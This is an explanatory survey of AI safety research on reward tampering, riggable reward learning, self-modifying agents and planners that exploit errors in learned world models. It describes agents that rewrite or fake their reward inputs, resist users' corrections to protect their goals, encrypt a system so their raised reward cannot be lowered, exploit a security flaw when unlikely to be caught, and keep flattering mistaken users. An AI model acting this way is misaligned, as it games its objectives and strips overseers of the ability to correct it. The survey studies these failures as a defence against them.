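Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Their theorem removes the motive for interfering, but they acknowledge that an allowed action could still delude the agent by accident. In the neutral position, for instance, the rule allows any tampering that leaves a reward of 0 unchanged.

Their own definition rules out two kinds of tampering that they say are also allowed in the lost position: forcing the reward to 0 and reversing its sign. After a loss, an honest sensor would report −1 with probability 2/3, whereas a reversed one would do so with probability 1/3. Reversing the sign would be allowed if the two candidates were equally likely, and the agent would then learn the opposite of what the judge wanted.

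In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that the sensor is accurate and considered agents whose observed rewards may be wrong in some states for any reason. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They prove that if any pattern of errors is possible, no strategy can do much better than the others in the worst case. As far as the robot can tell, either the high reward in the shower or the lower reward for baking a cake could be false.

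They then made the problem much easier, but an agent that used rewards only as evidence could still do almost as badly as possible. Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten rooms, the rewards it observes there range from 0.1 to 1, and it knows that at most two of these readings are wrong. It explores every room and settles in the one that seems best. If the errors swapped the best and worst rooms, it will collect a true reward of 0.1 forever when it could have had 1. Going back to check doesn't help, because each room gives the same reading every time.

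The paper doesn't show that this worst case is likely, but it does identify the weakness, which is that the robot can only learn about a room by standing in it. Everitt and colleagues recommend feedback about places other than the one the agent is in. This could come from stories, from watching an expert choose between options, or from a person's careful evaluation of a situation. If at most two places distort the feedback, reports from five places are enough, because at least three must be right and the agent can go with the majority. The vote fails if the source is wrong, since a person with a mistaken view of the shower would give the same wrong answer everywhere.

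### Testing whole plans

Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers one action and one reward. A real player makes many moves and learns while playing, so a test would have to apply to whole plans. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes such a test for an agent with two parts, a planner and a component that learns the reward function. The planner may use a plan only if, for every possible reward function, the learning component's expected later belief in that function equals its present belief.

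Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent limited to such plans has no direct incentive to corrupt the evidence it learns from, though it might still do so as a side effect of pursuing another goal. They warn that sometimes no plan will pass the test. If the planner already knows what the judge will say, it can predict which way the other component's beliefs will move, and under the test this counts as manipulation. A single Bayesian agent that used all its knowledge for both jobs would pass automatically, because it would already have taken the predictable evidence into account. Full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation, but using the test makes the design more complicated and still requires both parts to be Bayesian reasoners. Everitt and Hutter therefore don't consider either agent clearly easier to build.

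A plan can pass the test and still be bad. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) imagines an AI that considers two utility functions equally likely and learns which is right by asking people. The AI could ask casually or emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. None of these changes the AI's expected belief, so the test allows them all.

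### Asking a parent

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turned this objection into a theory of agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can change which reward function it expects to learn, and *unriggable* if they can't. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the correct reward function and the agent only discovers it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones still let the agent influence the outcome.

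In their main example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the first answer that either parent gives. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| Child's belief | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
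| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | None on average, but it settles the career if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks the career | Riggable |

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because a banker's 10 minus 1 is better than a doctor's 1. But if the child's career were already settled, whether as a banker or a doctor, the child would do better to ask the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never lead to sacrifices like this. Any riggable process does if the reward functions are reassigned among the answers in a suitable way.

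A chess example shows a subtler problem with unriggable processes. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal that white wins, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

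This shows why it matters whether a test has to hold only on average. The original rule for single actions has to hold in each state separately, and the formal theorem about plans has a similar requirement. A test that strict would reject both swapping the goals and leaving them alone, because in either case the agent's goal can be inferred from its side.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. But to match the child whose parents answer independently, the new process needs some odd reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The child therefore behaves as if it were discovering a different fact from the one its designers had in mind.

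### What the judge would have said

Their remedy is to ask what the agent would have learned if it had behaved differently. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own and put it in the envelope. If the agent is told instead to maximize the reward function that would have been there had nobody switched it on, replacing the contents achieves nothing, because doing so gives it no information about what would have been there. Designers can convert any learning process this way by choosing a fixed default behaviour and using the reward function that the agent would have learned by following it.

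Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard learner with this counterfactual version in a small grid. The money was one step north of the agent and the doctor's stethoscope one step south. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step cost 0.1. The default behaviour was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. An agent that hadn't asked either parent treated both careers as equally likely to be right. These are the strategies that the agents learned by trial and error, with their average true scores:

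| Parents' answers | Standard agent | True score | Counterfactual agent | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

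In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking them to stay undecided. It calculates its score as 4.9 because it credits itself with half the banker's reward. The test for whole plans would make this worse, because asking would predictably change the agent's belief and so fail the test, while refusing to ask would pass.

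The third result depends on treating the mother as correct. Nothing in the grid makes her a better authority than the father, and if his answer had counted instead, the standard agent would have scored 5.2. The counterfactual method protects whichever source the designers choose, but they still have to choose a good one.

They also have to choose a default behaviour that produces useful evidence. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't ask for specific information it needs, because only the evidence from the default behaviour counts. If the default never reaches the mother, the agent must do without her advice.

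Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Hibbard's agent had the same difficulty finding John Smith.

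## Rocks and diamonds: tampering with the reward function, its inputs and the model

So far the judge has mostly been a person, but in practice it is often a program on a computer that the agent might be able to reach. The agent could then interfere with the program's code, the feedback people use to train it, or the sensor readings it takes as input. Everitt and colleagues modeled all three kinds of tampering in small gridworlds and asked which designs would leave an agent with no reason to tamper.

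The basic gridworld is a board with one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and at each step it receives the reward

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond parameter starts at 1 and the rock parameter at −1. But the parameters are also squares on the board, and each one flips between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on it. A diamond in the goal area earns the agent 1 per step. If the agent flips the rock parameter and then brings in a rock as well, it earns 2 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

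The squares stand for any way an agent could access its own reward program. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an automated system administrator that finds a number in the computer's memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. The administrator raises the number, then starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it.

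Users often want to correct a reward function after seeing what the agent does, so an agent can influence the function without tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Usually, these include the agent leaving the code alone and not distorting the feedback. An agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

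### Reading incentives from a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else that matters as nodes connected by arrows. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. For an RL agent in the gridworld, two chains of arrows matter most:

action at step 1 → objects at step 2 → reward at step 2

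action at step 1 → parameters at step 2 → reward at step 2

The designers want the agent to use the first chain, but the second also leads to reward. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. Changing the parameters can be an instrumental goal only if the parameters lie on a chain from one of the agent's decisions to a reward, as they do here.

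Another rule is that if a variable affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A robot whose camera affects the reward only in this way might clean the lens but would gain nothing by painting over it.

These rules can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For instance, an RL agent has no reason to change a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, even though the diagram contains the same arrows.

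The conclusions also depend on what the designers put in the diagram. The gridworld has fixed time steps, but a 2019 version of the paper points out that a real agent might be able to manipulate them, fitting more steps into periods of high reward and fewer into periods of low reward. A diagram with fixed time steps can't show this possibility.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

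One way to remove the second chain is to have the agent judge possible futures with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that Ring and Orseau discussed. The agent predicts which objects would be in the goal area and uses its current reward function to calculate how much that would be worth, so flipping a parameter later doesn't change the result.

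The agent needs to be able to query the reward function about states it has never visited. This is usually feasible because the reward function is a program, although the agent has to describe the states in a form the program can read.

Planning with a model doesn't by itself prevent tampering. Many model-based agents learn to predict the reward signal and then choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. If such an agent accidentally walks over the rock parameter a few times, it can learn that rocks are worth 1 afterwards. It then has a reason to flip the parameter on purpose, even though the present reward function would still give a rock −1.

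An agent that uses its present reward function must also assume something about what it will do after that function changes. In an invented example, the agent has ten steps left. The direct route delivers the diamond after five steps but crosses the rock parameter. A detour avoids the parameter and takes seven steps. If the parameter flips, an agent that follows the new value will also bring in a rock, two steps after the diamond.

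The diamond would then earn 5 on the direct route and 3 on the detour. The rock would be in the goal area for the last three steps of the direct route, so it would add 3 to the observed reward but subtract 3 from the intended one. Four agents would see the choice like this:

| Agent | Expected score, direct route | Expected score, detour | Intended reward it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL agent | 8 | 3 | 2 |
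| Uses its present reward function and foresees the change in its behaviour | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses its present reward function but ignores the change | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tries to learn the intended reward | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The standard agent takes the direct route because it will be rewarded for fetching the rock. The second agent predicts that its later self would fetch a rock if it went that way, so it takes the detour. The third agent plans as if it will continue to seek only diamonds. It takes the shortest route, which crosses the parameter, but then fetches a rock.

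The fourth agent treats the reward parameters as evidence about what the user wants. It knows that its own footstep flipped the parameter, so it learns nothing about the user from the new setting. It takes the direct route and leaves the rocks alone.

Designers might choose between the second and third agents without noticing. Everitt and colleagues mention two common learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA judges an action partly by what the agent actually does next, so it may naturally account for changes in the agent's behaviour. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, so it may naturally ignore those changes.

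### When the user wants to change the goal

The second agent's foresight becomes a problem if the user made a mistake. The agent has the same reason to protect its reward function from the user as from accidents and intruders. In the diagram, its present action affects the later parameters, which affect its later actions and therefore the objects in the goal area. So it will try to keep the parameters as they are.

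The third agent has no reason to resist a new reward function, because it plans as if the change would make no difference to its behaviour. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. Everitt and colleagues consider this one only weakly corrigible, because it doesn't prevent corrections but doesn't protect the user's ability to make them either.

The agent may also make later changes to its reward function useless. Suppose it can start a diamond factory that nobody can stop. It predicts that the user will want only a million diamonds and will then try to change its reward function. It starts the factory anyway, because its current reward function values every diamond.

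The result for the third agent relies on two assumptions. First, the parameters must not affect the rest of the world directly. If other agents could read this agent's reward function before deciding whether to cooperate, it would have a reason to change the function, since doing so might win their cooperation. Second, the present reward function must score only the objects, not the later settings of the parameters.

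Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value*, calls the problem these agents solve the "easy problem" of wireheading. The designers already have a function that scores outcomes well, and they only have to make the agent apply it to possible futures instead of trying to increase the function's output. In the "hard problem", they don't have such a function. They might want the agent to satisfy a person, for example, without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy.

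### The expert and the fool

Another of the 2019 gridworlds includes part of the hard problem. The user may or may not want diamonds, and may or may not want rocks, with each possibility equally likely. The agent can ask an expert, who always gives the right answer, or a fool, who likes everything.

Suppose the agent has time to fetch one diamond and one rock. If it asks the expert, it fetches only what the user wants, which earns 1 per step on average. If it asks the fool, it fetches both and observes a reward of 2 per step, but the intended reward averages 0. A standard RL agent that treats the feedback as accurate therefore prefers the fool.

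Using the present reward function doesn't solve the problem when the function is supposed to change. Everitt and colleagues imagine an expert and a fool chasing the agent to give it their opinions. An agent that foresees changes in its own behaviour runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to run from either. In the original version of this gridworld, where nobody chases the agent, it may wander until it happens to meet one of them. It is more likely to meet the expert, so it usually ends up with the right goal. This depends on the layout of the board, and Everitt and colleagues warn that designers of real systems would have to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

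The agent that learns the intended reward does best if it understands its sources. It knows that the fool would approve of rocks whether or not the user wanted them, so the fool's answer doesn't change its beliefs. It looks for the expert because the expert's answer helps it choose what to fetch. It also has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback and to avoid starting a diamond factory that it might later regret.

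These advantages depend on a correct account of how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and the situation in which the agent receives it, including situations where the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent can't learn this account from experience alone, because it never observes the intended reward to check the feedback against. If the designers wrongly make the expert and the fool equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers. An unwanted rock would then get (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, and the agent would have no reason to avoid bringing it in.

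The counterfactual method that Armstrong and colleagues used for the child and its parents also works here. The default behaviour is a safe policy that stays on the left half of the board, where only the expert lives. The agent can learn from the whole board, but the fool can't affect its goal.

Designers can also combine the two attitudes to change. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that tries to learn the intended reward but ignores the consequences of any change to its account of the feedback. It would then have no reason to stop the designers from correcting that account, which is both essential and easy to get wrong.

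### Rewriting one's own utility function

A utility agent computes its own score instead of receiving it from another program, but it may be able to rewrite the utility function in its code. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would try not to, because its present goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it. Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, which can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the change is "useful according to the present utility function" (quoted by Hibbard).

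Hibbard proved a version of this in 2012. The agent's policy chooses both its next action and the policy it will use afterwards, which could be a completely different one. Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that the agent always chooses to keep its original policy, under three assumptions:

- Each step of delay reduces the value of utility by the same factor.
- The environment can't read or change the agent's program.
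- The agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to another policy were strictly better at some point. The new policy would then have to make a better choice than the original at some later point. But the original policy always chooses the best combination of an action and a next policy, so it could have made that choice too.

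The first assumption keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time. If the agent valued the near future differently once that future arrived, it might want to restrict its own later choices. The second assumption excludes cases in which someone inspects the agent's program and rewards the agent for having a different goal.

Hibbard argues that the agent can improve its predictions despite Proposition 4. It has to learn a better prediction method from its history, because it can't judge one by looking ahead with the method it already has. The framework already includes this kind of learning.

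Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found Hibbard's result too weak for safety. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, but another policy that the agent rates equally highly might still change it. He excludes this case by assuming that the agent won't modify itself without a gain. Everitt and colleagues wanted to show that no optimal policy would make a harmful change.

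### Three ways to value a rewrite

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which resemble some of those that Heinisch compared:

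- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its changed self will choose its actions.

Suppose that honest play is worth 0.5 per step on average. After the rewrite, the agent would no longer care how it played, and its moves would be worth 0.1 per step by the original function. If each step of delay reduces the value of utility by 10%, a constant utility of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 in total. The agents would then calculate:

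| Agent | Value of the rewrite | Value of honest play |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command to change its utility function. Afterwards it might care only about surviving to enjoy the new one, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being switched off. Everitt, Filan and colleagues do not say what determines which of these happens.

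The ignorant agent has no preference about typing the command, so it might type it by accident. It could also damage its own hardware because it doesn't see how the damage would affect its later play.

The realistic agent refuses, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, it expects less utility from a new policy that would act worse after even one of them, so it doesn't adopt that policy.

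The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its policy. A later version of the agent might behave badly in other situations, but this would never affect what it does. The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

The gridworld agents that use their present reward functions correspond to the last two types. The one that foresees changes in its behaviour is realistic, and the one that ignores them is ignorant. In 2016, ignorance looked like a defect because it exposed the agent to accidental damage. The later work on reward tampering treats it as a possible advantage because it also keeps the agent from resisting its designers.

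Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that realistic agents will resist corrections and, like the chess player that learns from a judge, may try to stop learning their utility function. Such agents may also stop exploring, because random experiments usually lower their expected utility.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice available, which no real agent will do in a complicated world. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that if an agent sometimes makes a slightly worse choice, its goals can drift until it loses all the value it could have achieved under its original utility function.

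The reason is that the agent gives less weight to the distant future. Let ε be the largest loss of expected utility that the agent might overlook when it makes a choice. Let γ be the weight it gives to utility one step later, so that utility at step t has a weight of γ^(t − 1) at the start. A rewrite that costs the agent an amount L from step t onwards looks like a loss of only γ^(t − 1) × L at step 1. The agent might therefore accept it whenever

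L ≤ ε / γ^(t − 1)

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, so the most the agent can expect is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the maximum of 10 by step 67. The more heavily the agent discounts the future, the faster the possible loss grows.

Other imperfections don't grow like this. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that always choose the action they judge best but have slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. Such an agent does worse than it should, but it won't knowingly make itself worse. With an error of 0.01 in its utility function and the same γ, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs.

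These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. Their agents can change themselves in any way at any time, with nobody to correct them. But the result makes the original theorem less reassuring, since that theorem covers only agents that never choose wrongly. It also makes the realistic agent's resistance to correction more worrying, because a person might notice the drift and want to reverse it.

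### Fake diamonds

An agent that refuses to change its utility function might still fake that function's inputs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem wouldn't stop the chess player from altering the chessboard program so that it reports a win.

In another of the 2019 gridworlds, the reward function takes as input only the nine squares on and around the agent. Two special squares let the agent add a fake rock or a fake diamond to this input. The fakes work like pictures taped in front of a camera, so they hide whatever is behind them and move with the agent. The agent gets the most reward by filling all nine squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

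The agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, so it has to memorise the route before it covers the view. This gives it some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could fill that camera's view with diamonds and still see where it was going.

Using the present reward function doesn't help here, because the function hasn't changed and would give a high score to a predicted view full of diamonds. The agent could instead judge futures by how its camera works now, before any tampering. Everitt and colleagues explain that this is harder because the reward function is usually a program that designers can give the agent, while the relationship between the world and a camera image is complicated and mostly outside the designers' control.

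The proposed remedy is Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, so that it gets no reward for pictures it taped up. In the diagram, the observations now affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has no reason to fake them, though it may have reason to make them clearer.

### Could the agent tamper with its beliefs instead?

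If beliefs determine the reward, the agent might try to change its beliefs. The 2019 version of the paper claims that none of the agents it discusses would have a reason to do this, because they judge actions by their current beliefs, as the cleaning robot does when it scores the predicted state of the room.

That version also includes a diagram in which the agent can alter its own memory. The memory at step 2 affects the reward at step 3 only through the agent's action in between, so the agent benefits only from making its memory more informative. Everitt and colleagues say that this covers many kinds of belief tampering, but not all.

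The 2021 version deals with the problem by using the two time labels described in the first section to specify which model produces each belief. The agent uses its present reward function to score future beliefs as its present model would form them. It then gains nothing by faking observations, because its present model takes the fakes into account. It also gains nothing by changing its model, because the changed model doesn't produce the beliefs the agent scores.

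The model and the reward function have to match because a belief is stored as numbers whose meaning depends on the model. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which (0.9, 0.1) in one model encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) in another. Suppose the first model lists the probability that the goal area contains a diamond and then the probability that it doesn't, and the second reverses the order. A reward function written for the first model uses the first number, which in the second model is the probability that there is no diamond.

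An agent that uses the first model and thinks the goal area is probably empty would store this belief as (0.1, 0.9) and get a score of 0.1. If it switched to the second model, it would store the same belief as (0.9, 0.1), and the old reward function would give it 0.9. The switch would raise its score without self-deception, since the agent would still think the goal area was probably empty. If only beliefs from the present model count, the agent gains nothing by switching.

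The reward function and the model also have to stay compatible as the agent learns. A new model may describe the world in terms that the old reward function can't take as input, as in de Blanc's ontological crises. Everitt and colleagues suggest that people could keep training the reward function on the agent's internal states, so that it develops along with the model.

### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

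Even if the model and the reward function match, the function may give the wrong reward for some beliefs. In a neural network, a belief can be a list of thousands of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, so the designers would probably have to train the reward function on examples rather than write it by hand. It might then work badly for beliefs unlike those examples.

This means the agent can also raise its score by looking for situations that would put it in a belief state that the reward function scores too highly. It can do this without changing its code, model or sensors, and its beliefs can be perfectly accurate.

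Image classifiers show how this might happen. Everitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which a few pieces of tape made a neural network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a person would still have seen a stop sign. They imagine a factory robot that puts coloured tape around the building until its reward function registers all the boxes as being in the right place. Basing the reward on the robot's beliefs helps only if the reward function correctly distinguishes the belief that it has only put up tape from a belief that the boxes have moved.

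The fake diamonds could cause the same kind of confusion as the one between Hibbard's light and the agent's picture of it. If the reward function picks out beliefs about the pictures instead of the real diamonds, the agent will go back to collecting pictures.

More training could correct these errors, but only if people notice them and the agent allows its reward function to be changed. An agent that protects its present reward function would have a reason to prevent the change, because the corrected function would no longer reward what it is doing. An agent that ignores the effects of future changes to its reward function would accept the correction, but it would go on exploiting the error until then.

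## The Doom player: planning in a learned model that is wrong

An agent can fail even when nothing is wrong with its utility function, sensors or memory. If its world model makes mistakes, a plan may have the best predicted result because of one of those mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into this problem in *World Models* when they trained a program to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game.

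In the version they used, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. The system has three parts:

- A vision network compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
- A prediction network takes these numbers, the player's action and a memory of earlier events. It predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies.
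- A very small controller chooses the action.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random and trained the two networks on them. They then trained the controller without the real game. The prediction network simulated the result of each action, and an evolutionary search kept the controllers that survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such strategies usually lead to situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller could also read the prediction network's memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internals.

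### Why randomness helped

The prediction network gives probabilities for what might happen next, and the simulation draws one possibility at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
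| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives for 210 steps, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful.

At the lowest temperature, the controller didn't need a trick to avoid fireballs. The simulation almost always followed its most likely prediction, in which no fireball appears, so the monsters didn't fire regardless of what the controller did. At higher temperatures, the monsters did fire. Tricks also became less reliable, presumably because a trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions fails when the sequence varies, while dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulation became so difficult that the controller learned less.

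The simulated scores would have been a bad guide to the right temperature, since the temperature with the best simulated score had the worst result in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the settings in the real game to find out which one worked.

### The best-looking of many plans

Selection alone can make a model too optimistic about the plan an agent chooses. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and its model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5.

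Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking of three equally good options falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Searching more plans increases the error, which would be about 3.2 with 1,000 plans and about 4.9 with a million.

The disappointment is smaller when some plans really are better, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirms. Suppose the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 plans then has an estimate of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, so searching was still worthwhile even though the plan is only half as good as it looked.

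Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods. In this case the agent should halve every estimate, which makes its expectations accurate but leaves the same plan on top. The adjustment changes the choice only if the model knows some plans better than others. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The share of an estimate to keep is then

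1/(1 + 0.5²) = 80% for a familiar plan

1/(1 + 2²) = 20% for an unfamiliar plan

After the adjustment, a familiar plan estimated at 2 is worth 1.6, and an unfamiliar plan estimated at 4 is worth 0.8. An agent that used the unadjusted estimates would choose the unfamiliar plan.

In the same way, a longer search can produce a plan that is worse in practice. If the model's errors are about the same size everywhere, considering more plans still helps on average. But a long search may reach strange plans for which the model had little training data, and the largest errors there can outweigh the real advantages of ordinary plans.

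### Why this isn't self-deception

The search for a Doom controller kept whatever behavior scored better in the learned model than it would in the real game. The prediction network stayed fixed while the controller trained, and the controller didn't need any of the failures that let the cleaning robot fool itself, such as forgetting what it had done or editing its beliefs.

The distinction matters because it affects whether an agent has a reason to accept correction. A robot that scores its later beliefs gains from a false belief, so it has a reason to protect that belief. An agent that scores predicted states does badly by its own utility function when the prediction is wrong, so it has no reason to keep the mistake, although it may not be able to find it.

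### Longer searches in recent systems

The problem is still common in 2026. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners that use released world models to reach a goal shown in an image. In each round, a typical planner predicts the results of 300 sequences of actions, keeps the best 30 and looks for similar ones. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round. In a task that required moving between two rooms through a door, the predicted results kept improving, but the share of plans that worked fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

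Not every planner had this problem. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

Measures of how unusual the model's predicted futures looked did little better than chance at spotting the bad plans, because the search had found plans whose predicted endings looked normal.

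Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found something similar with a simulated ant in a maze. Ten steps of optimisation reduced the real distance from the target, measured on the model's internal scale, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the real distance was 23.4, and the gap between it and the predicted distance had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

The model picked the best of eight plans 12% of the time when a long search against it had produced all eight, which is no better than chance, and 22% of the time when a separate network trained on recorded movements had proposed them. Choosing among 100 such proposals without optimising them reduced the distance to 20.2. A model can therefore be useful for comparing ordinary plans even if a long search against it works poorly.

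Language models can make the same kind of mistake when they simulate an environment. In an example from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent in a text adventure tries dancing in a closet. The simulated game displays a message that the agent can't dance there, then awards it ten points. The agent notices the points, and the error affects what it does next.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which probably limited the damage. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that some failures come from poor search, since another planner with the same model and computing budget avoids them.

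### When experience corrects the model

If the Doom controller tried its trick in the real game, a fireball would hit it. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeating the whole process for harder tasks: playing the real game, retraining the model on the results, and training the controller again. This works well for plans that the model overrates, because the agent tries them and sees the real result, but less well for plans that the model underrates. If a plan is really worth 5 but the model rates it 2, an agent with a safe option worth 3 will never try it.

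*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further obstacle: an agent's model may be unable to represent the truth. In one example, an agent can report a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it. Exploiting it earns 100 points if the agent isn't caught and loses 100 if it is. The agent should exploit the flaw only if the chance of being caught is below 45%.

Suppose the true chance of getting caught is 80%, so exploiting the flaw loses 60 points on average. An agent that can represent any probability will learn this after enough attempts. But if its model allows only probabilities up to 10%, its estimate can never rise above 10%. It will expect at least 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points and keep exploiting the flaw, however often it gets caught. An agent whose model allows only probabilities above 90% will always report the flaw, even if nobody would ever catch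 it.

The other main example is an assistant that can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Its model uses a single number θ for both actions, so agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose agreeing actually wins approval 60% of the time and correcting 80%. An assistant that always agrees sees 60% approval and sets θ to 0.6. It concludes that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects sees 80% approval, sets θ to 0.2, and keeps correcting. Both beliefs are stable, but only the second leads to the better action. If the model had a separate number for each action, an assistant that tried both would learn that correcting wins approval more often.

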